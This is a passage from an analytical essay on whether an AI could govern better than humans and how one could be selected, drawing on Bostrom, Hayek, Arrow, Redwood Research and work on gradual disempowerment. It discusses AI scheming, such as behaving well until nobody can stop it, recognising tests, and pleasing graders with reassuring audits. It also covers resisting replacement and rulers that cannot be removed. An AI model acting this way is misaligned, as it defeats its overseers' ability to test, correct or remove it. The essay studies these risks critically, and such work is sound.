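Chen's *Machine Ruling* (2015) is an early and unusually full statement of the benefits. Chen lists "greed, fear, selfishness, deceit, and myopia" as human weaknesses that machines do not have. Officials forget things and decide on limited information, whereas machines could use far more. Governments also hide information and treat groups unequally, and Chen expects machines to largely correct both problems. A human manager can supervise at most some tens of people, so governments need layers of officials, but a machine could deal with every citizen directly. When an experienced official dies, the successor has to learn from scratch, while a machine can copy its memory to the next one.

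Chen also sketches how such a government would work. Some software agents would write policies and others would carry them out. Each person would have an agent that tracked and supervised them and arranged their daily schedule. A checking program would correct or shut down any agent that departed from the ethics and goals stored in a central module. People would write the first version of the system, which would later create, change and remove its own agents.

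The speed, memory and reach in Chen's list follow from what computers are, but honesty does not. A computer has no relatives to hire, but one that pursues a landlord's income will serve the landlord tirelessly. The scheme therefore depends on the ethics module, and Chen lists how to achieve "correct" ethics among the open technical challenges, along with data storage and transmission. The paper gives good reasons to think that a machine could avoid fatigue and narrow attention, but hardly any to think that it would pursue the right goals.

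Short terms also don't fit the second premise well, because they are a feature of the office, not of the ruler's mind. Voters impose them on purpose. A ruler with a fifty-year term could plan a sewer system properly, but nobody could dismiss that ruler until the term ended. Self-interest can also be useful, because a mayor who wants to be re-elected has a reason to find out why tenants are angry. A ruler without that wish would need some other reason to listen.

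The fourth premise is open to doubt because the strengths may depend on features that machines lack. Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that people know murder is wrong because they know what suffering feels like, that this knowledge requires a central nervous system, and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one. He compares an AI that displays empathy to a psychopath who has learned to imitate it. He thinks its ethics would have no grounding and could change as soon as a calculation favoured something else.

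Stewart may be right that no artificial system could feel anything, though this is disputed. But it seems possible to act well on what other people have learned by suffering. People who have never been homeless write housing law, partly by relying on what homeless people tell them. There is also reason to worry less than Stewart does about sudden changes. Bostrom points out that an agent with a final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, usually has a reason to keep that goal, because a future self with different goals would stop working toward it. This would make a ruler's values more stable, whether they were good or bad.

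### Starting from the best human ruler

A stronger version of the argument avoids most of these doubts by leaving out exotic minds. It starts with the best ruler in history, or just a very good mayor, and adds only speed, memory and consistency. The mayor already has judgement and kindness, so nobody has to show that a machine could have them. One example would be a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain. Bostrom thinks such a copy might inherit the original person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. He also warns that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

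Each of these additions could also make the mayor worse in some ways. If the mayor thought a thousand times faster, a ten-minute conversation with a tenant would feel like a week, and a four-year term like four thousand years. Patience that was ample for ordinary meetings might not be enough. With perfect memory, the mayor would remember every insult, and part of what people call forgiveness may just be forgetting. Greater consistency would stop the mayor from treating two similar families differently on a bad day, but it might also remove the hesitation that leads a decent official to make an exception.

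The mayor also earned her good record while courts could overrule her, colleagues could tell her she was wrong, and voters could remove her. Her years in office therefore provide little evidence about how she would behave without these checks.

But the existence claim requires only one possible case in which a person's character survives enhancement. As Yampolskiy notes, the same person can act very differently when tired or under stress. A mayor who was always rested would therefore differ from the real mayor no more than the real mayor already varies. It is hard to believe that such a mind is impossible, or that it would govern no better than the original. Her speed and memory could also increase in small steps that stopped before her character changed.

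This establishes less than supporters of AI rule usually want. The rested mayor does better than the actual mayor under the same laws and with the same council. It is much less certain that she would do better ruling alone than the actual mayor does with those laws and that council, because the current system includes people whose job is to catch the mayor's mistakes.

### Intelligence and goals

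The stronger version of the argument takes good values from a human. For minds built in other ways, supporters need some reason to think that great ability and good values can go together. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis provides one. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes without moving along the other.

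Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis could hold even if there were objective moral truths that motivated anyone who fully grasped them, because a mind might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

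If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent mind could have a lasting commitment to governing people well. It could also care only about park benches, as in Bostrom's example. For every possible ruler that uses its abilities to house people, there is another with the same abilities that uses them to keep people homeless, so the thesis supports the existence of good and bad designs equally. Bostrom states in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not make a human-respecting goal easy to install. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values.

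Someone who rejects the orthogonality thesis because they believe intelligence leads to goodness, as the young Yudkowsky did, can draw the stronger conclusion that any sufficiently intelligent mind would qualify as a better ruler. Few advocates of AI rule need this claim, but they do have to address Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, which develops Omohundro's argument about power-seeking. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to stay in existence and to keep those goals unchanged. Even an excellent ruler would have some reason to resist replacement, because it could do no more good after leaving office. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would choose to change its goals. For instance, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it. The possible minds therefore also include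 a ruler that has bound itself in this way to step down when asked.

### Knowledge that never reaches the ruler

Some bad government may result from the work of governing itself, rather than from the defects in rulers considered so far. If so, no mind could avoid it. The best-known argument of this kind began as a dispute about socialist planning. According to *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no market prices, so planners could not compare one use of them with another. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them when shortages appeared and lowering them when goods piled up.

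The economist Friedrich Hayek shifted the dispute to knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), arguing that an economy runs largely on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Statistics leave such facts out because statisticians must group things that differ in ways that may matter. Prices let people act on these facts without anyone collecting them. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and thousands of users economise, though hardly any of them know why it rose.

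Hayek wrote that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the dispersed information to have reached the same solution as the market, but he argued that the information never comes together in one place. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) leaves a godlike planner outside its model because Mises and Hayek "wrote about flesh-and-blood policy agents". A superintelligence would be neither flesh-and-blood nor godlike, so Mises and Hayek's conclusions do not automatically apply to it.

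Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that can travel, and it lets the centre process much more data. They model a firm with a headquarters and N local managers. When headquarters runs the sites together, a manager's extra effort becomes λ times as valuable. A manager working alone could get a share α of the value that the same effort has in partnership with headquarters. If headquarters can handle the details of only K sites, and the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

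λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

With eleven sites and an α of one half, coordination has to make effort more than 8.8 times as valuable for the condition to hold if headquarters can handle only two sites. If it can handle all eleven, 1.6 times is enough. The formula applies only once local knowledge can be moved to headquarters. When it can't be, in their model it is better to leave ownership with the managers, as Hayek would have expected.

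Mrs. Fields Cookies, for example, centralised in this way in the 1980s. Its headquarters used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. However, a city must first decide what counts as output, whereas a biscuit company already knows what it is trying to maximise and the model defines success as total output. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that machines may struggle with rare situations and unusual preferences, though they expect such cases to become less important as AI improves.

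A deeper reply is that some of the knowledge does not exist until people act. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so a planner with perfect records of what they wanted in 1978 would have missed it. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* makes the same point about prices, which it treats as conjectures that people test by bargaining. Even an AI company, Thinking Machines, wrote in July 2026 that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held (Wall Street Journal passage, reprinted in DBx 2026).

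The Walkman is good evidence that surveys can miss demand for a new product, but weaker evidence that no planner could have found that demand. Morita guessed it from watching people carry large stereos to the beach, and a machine might make similar guesses and test them. Simulations have not settled whether a planner could do this. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares planning arrangements by computer, but it gives all of them a fixed allocation problem, so none has to discover anything new.

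Either way, the objection applies mainly to a ruler that replaces people's choices with its own. A ruler could instead give families housing vouchers, let builders try unfamiliar kinds of flat, and see which ones people choose. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou similarly finds that AI strengthens the case for certain forms of planning but that Hayek's central argument survives. The claim that a better ruler exists among possible minds also survives, but that ruler would leave a great many decisions to the people it governs.

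*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) extends the worry from markets to disagreement in general. People looking at the same event notice different dangers, and Takahashi argues that together they detect errors that no single way of interpreting the world would. For example, a councillor who uses a wheelchair sees at once that a planned building has no lift. An AI could try to reproduce this by running many models with different outlooks. That would probably catch more errors than one model would, if the models really differed, but something in the system would still have to decide which warnings to act on.

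### Wishes that do not add up

Suppose the ruler overcomes all of this and knows exactly what everybody wants. It may still find that the group has no collective preference for it to carry out. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed the problem in the eighteenth century, and three voters are enough to show it. Ana, Ben and Cem have to choose whether a housing budget goes to shelters, rent subsidies or new flats:

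| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | shelters | subsidies | new flats |
| Ben | subsidies | new flats | shelters |
| Cem | new flats | shelters | subsidies |

Ana and Cem prefer shelters to subsidies. Ana and Ben prefer subsidies to new flats. Ben and Cem prefer new flats to shelters. So each option loses to another by two votes to one, and each of the six possible rankings goes against a majority on at least one pair. For example, ranking shelters first, subsidies second and new flats last overrides Ben and Cem, who prefer new flats to shelters.

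In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for conditions that sound mild:

- The method works whatever rankings people have, and its result never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
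- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method meets all of these conditions, so no method can be relied on to find an acceptable group ranking in every case. A group can still have a clear preference, as it would if all three voters had put shelters first. Greater intelligence does not help, because the obstacle is in the wishes themselves, which the ruler already knows perfectly.

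One way out is to use more than rankings. Suppose an AI could measure how strongly people feel about each option. Ana gives shelters 10 points, subsidies 9 and new flats 0. Ben gives subsidies 10, new flats 2 and shelters 0. Cem gives new flats 10, shelters 5 and subsidies 4. Subsidies win with 23 points, against 15 for shelters and 12 for new flats. But if Cem is homeless and the choice matters three times as much to him as to the others, tripling his points gives new flats 32, subsidies 31 and shelters 25, so new flats win. An AI might measure need better than a council does, but somebody still has to decide whether each person's scale should count equally or whether greater need should weigh more, and by how much.

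Some disagreements are easier to settle than this one. If the only question is how much to spend, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority preferences don't form a cycle, and the middle voter's choice beats every alternative. An AI could make cycles rarer by helping people see a complicated dispute as a simpler one. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would not act in the original dispute, but someone still has to allocate the budget.

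### Consulting everyone

In practice the ruler would also have to find out what people want, and they may have reasons to mislead it. Suppose the city votes first between shelters and subsidies, then between the winner and new flats. If everyone votes honestly, shelters win the first vote and new flats win the second, which is the outcome Ana likes least. If she pretends to prefer subsidies to shelters, subsidies win both votes, and she gets her second choice instead of her third.

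In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a limit on rules that choose among options using only people's rankings and no element of chance. If at least three options could win, either one person controls the outcome or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The incentive to misreport is even simpler when a system scores the strength of feelings, because a family that knows its answers will determine whether it gets a flat has good reason to say it is desperate.

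The most hopeful reply is that AI could consult people on a scale that no council can manage. Cosmos Institute quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that AI "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans". Ten-minute interviews with a million adults would take one human interviewer about eighty years of full-time work. Many copies of an AI system could do them in an afternoon, ask follow-up questions, and interview the same people again a month later. This would improve on elections, which collect only a few choices from each voter every few years. It would also give the government much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought could never reach a central authority.

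It would do less about misreporting. The AI could check answers against rent records or watch how people behave, as Chen's personal agents would. But people who know that their behaviour counts will adjust it too, and many of them would not want to be watched. Economists have designed payment schemes under which people do best by answering honestly, typically by charging them for the cost that their answers impose on others. These schemes work reasonably well for some auctions, but they are an awkward way to divide a housing budget because a pound means much more to a homeless person than to a landlord.

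Human governments face all these limits too. Councils have cycles and lobbyists, and they know far less than Hayek's shippers and estate agents. So the limits restrict how much better than humans an AI could govern, but they do not refute the claim that it could govern better. A council with the same AI could also run the same interviews.

### What "better" means, and how likely it is

The case for a better ruler is easiest to accept if "better" means only a modest improvement. A mind that made the same decisions as an existing council, but never lost a file and answered applications in a day instead of six months, would leave nearly everyone better off. It is hard to see why such a mind could not exist.

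More ambitious standards can make the claim that a better ruler exists true but useless. Suppose "better" means that a majority prefers the result, and the council serving Ana, Ben and Cem is building new flats. A ruler that paid for subsidies would be better than the council, because Ana and Ben prefer subsidies to flats. A ruler that built shelters would be better still, because Ana and Cem prefer shelters to subsidies. But the original council would be better than the ruler that built shelters, because Ben and Cem prefer flats to shelters. On this standard a better ruler always exists, but switching to a better one three times brings back the original council. Anyone who argues that AI would govern better therefore has to say whose good counts, how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, and what happens when people disagree about the answers.

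The existence of a good ruler among possible minds also doesn't establish how likely people are to get one. With infinitely many possible minds, the fraction that would govern well depends on the order in which someone lists them, just as one can list the whole numbers so that even numbers seem rare. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would eventually list every mind, by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode one. He adds that Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a general test for whether a program is a mind. The theorem also rules out a general test for whether a program would govern well, although people may still be able to prove things about particular programs.

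An AI ruler would come from training, not from a random draw from Yampolskiy's list. Good training could usually produce a mind that governs well even if such minds are extremely rare in the list, and training might never produce one even if they are common there.

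## Why a good ruler may be hard to pick or build

Even if training sometimes produces a mind that would govern well, people have to distinguish it from the others before it holds power. Critics of the selection claim think people could easily get this wrong, even with careful tests and honest examiners.

### What a passed test is worth

Even an accurate test could pass more bad AI rulers than good ones. Suppose one AI candidate in 100 would rule well, and a test passes 99% of good candidates and only 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are good and 99 of those pass, while 9,900 are bad and 495 of those pass. Only 99 of the 594 that pass, or one in six, would rule well. Bad candidates are so common that the 5% of them that pass outnumber all the good ones.

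A second test of the same accuracy helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It passes 98 of the 99 remaining good candidates and about 25 of the 495 bad ones, so a candidate that passes both tests has about an 80% chance of being good. A third such test raises this to almost 99%.

However, whatever got the bad candidates through the first test may also get them through the second. If both tests consist of written questions about moral dilemmas, and these candidates have learned what examiners like to read, then all 495 pass again, and the probability stays near one in six however many times the examiners repeat the test. The real result would probably be somewhere in between. But if one bad candidate in 200 can pass any test the examiners think of, about 50 survive every round, and the probability never rises above about two-thirds.

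It therefore matters more that tests fail for different reasons than that there are many of them. The same is true when judges average their scores. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates a judge's bias, meaning lasting preferences, from chance variation between one judgement and the next. If the correlation between any two judges' biases is ρ, then k judges remove bias about as well as this number of independent judges:

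k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Twelve judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are together no more accurate than 1.1 independent judges. Combining their verdicts reduces chance error to 0.29 of a single judge's, which makes the verdicts much more consistent but leaves them almost as biased as one judge's.

The best reply to the example is that the figure of one in 100 is invented. Developers don't draw candidates at random, and if their training were good enough to make half of the candidates good, a candidate that passed the test once would be 95% likely to be good. But knowing that half were good would require a record of how earlier candidates governed, and nobody has one. Developers could estimate the share from how their systems behave in smaller jobs, but the estimate would be useful only if behavior in small jobs predicts behavior in large ones.

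Another reply is that AI systems can be tested in ways human politicians cannot, because researchers can examine what goes on inside a system as well as what it does. Interpretability tools make mistakes, but their results don't depend on how persuasively a system writes, so one inspection might be worth more than ten further sets of questions. Still, these tools are only partly independent of behavioural tests. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research about letting AI systems manage the risks of AI, notes that researchers would first have to check such methods against behaviour in some other case, and would then need a reason to think the methods still work in the new one.

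### Proof instead of testing

If a mathematical proof could show that a candidate would rule well, testing it would be unnecessary. Something like this is possible for a simple noughts-and-crosses program, because a person can verify its source code. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and criticizes researchers for working on the problem without showing that it can be solved. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

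He also quotes Yudkowsky's reply to earlier pessimists that a single possible friendly mind could disprove the claim that friendly AI is impossible in theory. But people would have to recognise such a mind before they could appoint it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the problem might be beyond human ability, or that people might not solve it in time.

Yampolskiy thinks anything short of complete safety is too little when human survival is at stake. No human ruler has ever met that standard. It seems excessive for an AI official whom a council can dismiss, but more reasonable for a ruler that might be permanent. Present AI systems are excellent at proving theorems, but a proof would also need someone to state exactly what it means to govern well.

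### Why the top scorer disappoints

Examiners might rank the candidates and take the best, but the highest score is likely to be too high by chance, even if nobody cheats and the trials are unbiased. Suppose a council houses 400 families with its budget, and twenty AI systems compete to replace it. Each system would actually house 380, but a trial gives each one a score that is equally likely to be 50 too high or 50 too low. At least one system will almost certainly score 430, since the chance that none does is about one in a million. If the council gives that system the budget, 20 fewer families get homes.

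*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of each option and pick the highest. The effect grows with the number of candidates, so a wider search makes the winning score less trustworthy. If the candidates are all equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates, 1.87 with twenty and 2.5 with a hundred.

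When candidates differ in quality, picking the top scorer is still better than picking at random. But comparing its score with the existing government's record can be misleading. People know from years of experience roughly how many families the council houses. The AI's figure comes only from the trial used to select it, so it may be inflated by luck.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in AI systems that improve themselves. Small language models rewrote their own instructions, kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions, and repeated this many times. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most proposed rewrites made the models worse. In theory, a model could get steadily worse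 while appearing to improve at every step, though Hu and Tang did not find this in their main experiments.

One remedy is to score the first and last versions on questions that played no part in the selection. In a test with 64 fresh questions, the reported improvement was right on average, although a single estimate was typically about 6 points off. A city could similarly reserve some trials until after it had chosen a system. However, a fresh trial of a government needs a new place or several more years, and may need to include a recession. Simulated cities cost much less, but if the simulator is wrongly built so that landlords never raise rents in response to a subsidy, every simulated city will have the same error.

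### Good results for the wrong reasons

The candidates considered so far were already built, with fixed qualities for examiners to discover. In practice, developers also use scores while building a candidate, and this can do more harm than a misleading final exam.

Suppose a housing planner trains on 1,000 practice cases marked by city officials. In 990 cases, the officials give the highest mark to the plan that houses the most families. In the other ten, that plan involves admitting that one of the officials' favourite schemes has failed, so they mark it down. A planner that aims to house the most families therefore scores 990, while one that aims to please the officials scores 1,000. The examples for Hibbard's machine fitted several aims equally well, but these cases push the planner towards the wrong aim, pleasing officials, and more cases marked by the same officials would push it further.

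The two planners would be hard to tell apart in ordinary use. They would start to behave differently once pleasing the officials was no longer rewarded, for instance because the officials had stopped grading the planner's work. A third planner might have some unrelated aim, understand that it is in training, and do what the officials want so that they will not change it, which AI researchers call scheming.

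A system can also have the right aims and still pick up bad habits. Redwood Research suggests that evolution may have rewarded motivated reasoning in humans, and that training could similarly give AI systems biases that help during training but cause serious trouble later. For example, if graders prefer a finished plan to an honest "wait and see", a system may learn to always act, even though a government sometimes does best by leaving things alone.

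Companies have strong reasons to fix faults, but Redwood Research points out that the commercial incentive mainly covers faults that show up quickly and annoy customers. The faults that remain will tend to be in long projects whose results are hard to check, and much of government consists of such projects.

One reply is that builders can look for such faults in ways that are impossible with people. They can write practice cases in which housing families and pleasing officials conflict, and have people with no stake in the answers mark them. They can run the same system many times while changing what it knows. Redwood Research suggests testing a way of reasoning by checking what it would have predicted in some past situation, which is hard to do with human experts because they can't forget how things turned out. These tests should catch many wrong aims, and laboratories already run such experiments.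 They work less well for conflicts the builders haven't thought of.

Redwood Research also replies in a post that builders may not need to make the first system perfect if it is good enough to find its own faults and improve its successors, which would in turn improve theirs. Redwood calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how hard it is to reach. The post also proposes that humans keep control of long-run decisions, such as how Earth should be governed, so it is not a plan for an AI ruler.

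Whether an AI system can correct its own faults and vet its successor seems to depend on the fault. A system whose only fault is forecasting rents badly can notice its errors and correct them, but one that aims to please would write a reassuring audit of its successor even if the successor were flawed. In Arbuzov's model, a team that hires its own replacements has a similar problem, because the members' biases affect who joins the panel that makes the next appointment.

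### Conduct without power

The natural way to find out whether a candidate can be trusted is to watch it at work. How much this tells people depends on how differently a bad candidate would have acted:

odds that it is good, after watching = odds before × (chance that a good candidate acts this way ÷ chance that a bad one does)

A careless or greedy system would probably misbehave within ten years, so a clean record over that time is strong evidence against those faults. But a system that waits to misbehave until nobody can stop it would also have a clean record. The likelihood ratio for that fault is about one, so ten years of good conduct barely change the odds that a system has it.

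A candidate's record can mislead even if the candidate is entirely honest. A system that has only advised a council has never been able to postpone an election or shut down a newspaper, so its record doesn't show whether it would do so if it could. Power also changes the information a ruler gets, because people stop bringing bad news to someone who can ruin them. Perhaps an AI would cope with this better than most people do, but its years as an adviser would not show whether it would.

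Redwood Research expects behavioural tests to be useful for improving AI systems but not to give high assurance, even if scheming is dealt with separately. Some of the most important actions, such as building a more capable AI or urging a drastic policy on a government, are too risky to try as a test. The tests would also be much smaller in scale than real use, which might involve hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI working together for months.

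Supporters of AI rule can answer that AI is still far easier to test than any human. Examiners could put 10,000 copies of a candidate in simulated crises and give each one apparently unlimited power, which would produce evidence that voters have never had about a president. If the system abused its power in one crisis out of 1,000, the examiners would expect to see about ten cases, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 22,000.

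This argument is strong as long as the candidate can't tell that the crisis is simulated. But today's models are getting better at recognising tests, and a more advanced candidate might notice inconsistencies in a simulated country that its examiners miss. The method therefore works best on weaker systems. Redwood Research recommends relying on AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, partly because people can oversee it more easily. A city that followed this advice would be safer but give up some of the benefit that made AI rule attractive.

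Supporters also propose granting power in steps. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, is among the fullest recent defences of handover. Bentham's Bulldog would have AI systems prove themselves in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise on major decisions for a period before taking them over. The systems would also need stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values, and strong evidence that they are not scheming.

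Giving an AI power in steps is better than giving it all at once, because steps would expose incompetence and most kinds of greed before either could do much damage. They work less well against a system patient enough to behave well until nobody can stop it. A city might give a system a tenth of the housing budget, then half, then all of it, then the police and the courts. At every stage but the last, somebody else could still take the power back, so the final handover is the first real test of how the system behaves when nobody can.

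### Human leaders are badly chosen too

Much of this also applies to human rulers. Elections reward skill at campaigning, which overlaps only partly with skill at governing. Voters rarely see a candidate command an army before electing them to do so. The winner of a crowded race has probably had some luck, and some politicians behave well only until their power is secure.

Experts are inconsistent even when they judge finished work. Arbuzov describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which sent the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted, and in 2021 it was 50.6%. Choosing a ruler is harder than choosing a paper because the ruler's work hasn't been done yet. This applies to humans as well as AI, so critics have to show that selecting AI rulers unreliably would have worse results than selecting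 humans unreliably.

A good AI ruler may be hard to pick or build, partly because people's thousands of years of experience with how rulers go wrong is all with humans. Human rulers are limited by age and by their need for officials and soldiers, who may refuse to cooperate. Officials also have different faults, so a dishonest inspector in one town may have an honest colleague in the next. If copies of one AI do all of these jobs, they share the same faults, and a second opinion from another copy adds very little. But a fault found in one copy can be fixed in all of them. Whether such uniform government is good depends on how well people chose the original.

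### Who does the selecting

People who choose a ruler might also not want a good one. Suppose two systems pass every test, but one of them would break up large companies, including the company that made both systems. The company would probably release the other one, and could sincerely believe that system had better judgement. A government would face the same temptation if it had to choose between a system that would investigate ministers and one that wouldn't.

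The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) includes the possibility that advanced AI would give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it. Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that reliable control can make this worse, because a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. In his view, the basic issue is how much power a system confers, whether on its user or on itself. On that view, progress in alignment makes it easier to build an AI that governs well, but also easier to build one that obeys a bad human ruler.

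Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could restrict AI systems that serve one party's narrow interests, perhaps by building the ruling systems in an international project. He also suggests that governments could act only on plans that leading systems from several companies all accept, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. Requiring agreement would make it harder for any one company to promote its own interests, because its rivals' systems would have no reason to accept a plan that favored it.

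Combining different companies' systems would do less to correct faults they share. Leading models learn from much of the same text, and Arbuzov cites research showing that their errors are correlated, although panels of different models agree with human raters better than one strong model does. If three systems' biases had a correlation of 0.9, the formula for judges would make them worth about 1.07 independent systems. The systems could also all fail to catch a bias toward an interest the companies share, such as light regulation of AI companies.

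The opinions of the people choosing an AI ruler matter as well as their interests. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI rulers that sometimes hold moral views no humans hold, and suggests surveying philosophers on whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best people. But a new moral discovery and a new moral mistake may both look strange at first. The philosophers could judge whether a system's arguments were clever and consistent, but they would have more trouble judging whether its conclusions were right. They also disagree with each other about most of the theories such a system would be choosing between, so the survey's result might depend heavily on who picked the philosophers.

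### A ruler that nobody chose

Decisions may also move to AI without anyone selecting it to govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how ordinary competition could cause this. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers decides faster and more cheaply than one that waits for a manager, so the slower firm has to copy it or lose business. States face similar pressure from rivals in defence and economic planning. Each decision to delegate can be sensible for whoever makes it, and the shift can happen without any AI system seeking power.

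Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Besides votes, a state needs people to earn the income it taxes, staff its offices, and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Once AI does most of this work, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. Crime and corruption might fall and public services improve during the change, so citizens could lose their influence while government seemed to be getting better.

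If this is right, choosing each system well is not enough. The tax system might be excellent at collecting tax and the police system excellent at preventing crime, yet nobody would have picked the arrangement as a whole. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a feedback loop that would speed up the process. When officials see human deliberation as inefficient, they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the AI's decisions, which makes deliberation look even less worthwhile.

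The sharpest criticism of this account is that the people in it hardly react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that it includes feedback that makes the process worse but none that would slow it down. People organise and fight over new technology, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives. Jedlička borrows a war historian's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal responsibility for AI agents, similarly predicts political remedies, because humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

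Jedlička is probably right that the process would not run smoothly, and a country that saw it coming might stop it. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues would say that votes and protests work partly because governments depend on citizens in these ways, so opposition would be strongest early on, when there was least to object to. They also expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the money influencing voters and governments. The balance between public opposition and corporate influence is hard to predict and could well differ between countries.

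### Popper's question

These difficulties become less serious if people can remove a bad ruler. The philosopher Karl Popper, who had seen democracy collapse in Austria and across Europe, made this the centre of his political thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was answering Plato, who had seen Athenian voters condemn Socrates to death and concluded that philosophers should rule, because their knowledge would preserve the city and keep them incorruptible.

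Popper thought that "Who should rule?" was the wrong question. *Who Should Decide?* (2010) summarises his argument that reliably good and wise governments are hard to find, so institutions should stop bad ones from doing too much damage. *Plato contra Popper on ‘Who should rule?’* quotes a later passage in which Popper finds it odd that even Rousseau, a great theorist of democracy, accepted Plato's question. In Der Spiegel (1987), Popper divided all states into those where people can remove the government without bloodshed and those where they cannot.

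A rough calculation suggests that being able to remove a bad ruler can turn an expected loss into an expected gain. Suppose an AI ruler has passed only the single test, so it has a one in six chance of being good. Each year, a good ruler houses ten more families than the council would have, and a bad one houses ten fewer. If the ruler stays for fifty years and can't be removed, the city has a one in six chance of gaining 500 homes and a five in six chance of losing 500, for an expected loss of about 333. If citizens can remove a bad ruler after four years and bring back the council, the expected result is a gain of 50. Even if they also removed half of the good rulers by mistake, the expected gain would be about 12.

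Removal works so well here because it adds a second test with different errors. Citizens can see what the ruler did, which examiners had to predict. But the calculation assumes that the harm shows within four years and that the city can recover from it. A ruler that stopped repairing the sewers might look thrifty for a decade before the damage showed. A very capable ruler might also be good at hiding its failures, particularly if it produced the city's statistics.

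Bentham's Bulldog objects to human control over a much wiser AI, comparing it to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. A veto over every move would make Carlsen play worse, but Popper argues for something more like a chess club's power to replace its coach. The club can see whether its members are winning without understanding all of the coach's advice. The Carlsen comparison also assumes that people know who the better player is and agree on what counts as winning, and both are in dispute with AI rulers.

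Selection still matters if we start from Popper's question. Voters who can dismiss a government still need a better one to replace it, and a bad government can do serious harm in four years. But candidates don't have to meet as high a standard if voters really can remove them.

### Whether people could take power back

Bentham's Bulldog recommends that an early handover include a legal process for humans to take back control, something like a constitutional convention. The essay argues that leaving humans in charge could also be a lasting mistake, since they have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods.

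Wrongly keeping power in human hands is easier to correct than wrongly giving it to an AI. Human rulers die, quarrel with each other and depend on people who may stop obeying them. A society with human rulers can still give power to an AI later, when the AI will probably be better and people will know more about it. But people could take power back from an AI that controlled the police and the power stations only if it let them. A good ruler might do so willingly, so a legal process for removing an AI would be less reliable against a bad ruler, which people would have more need to remove.

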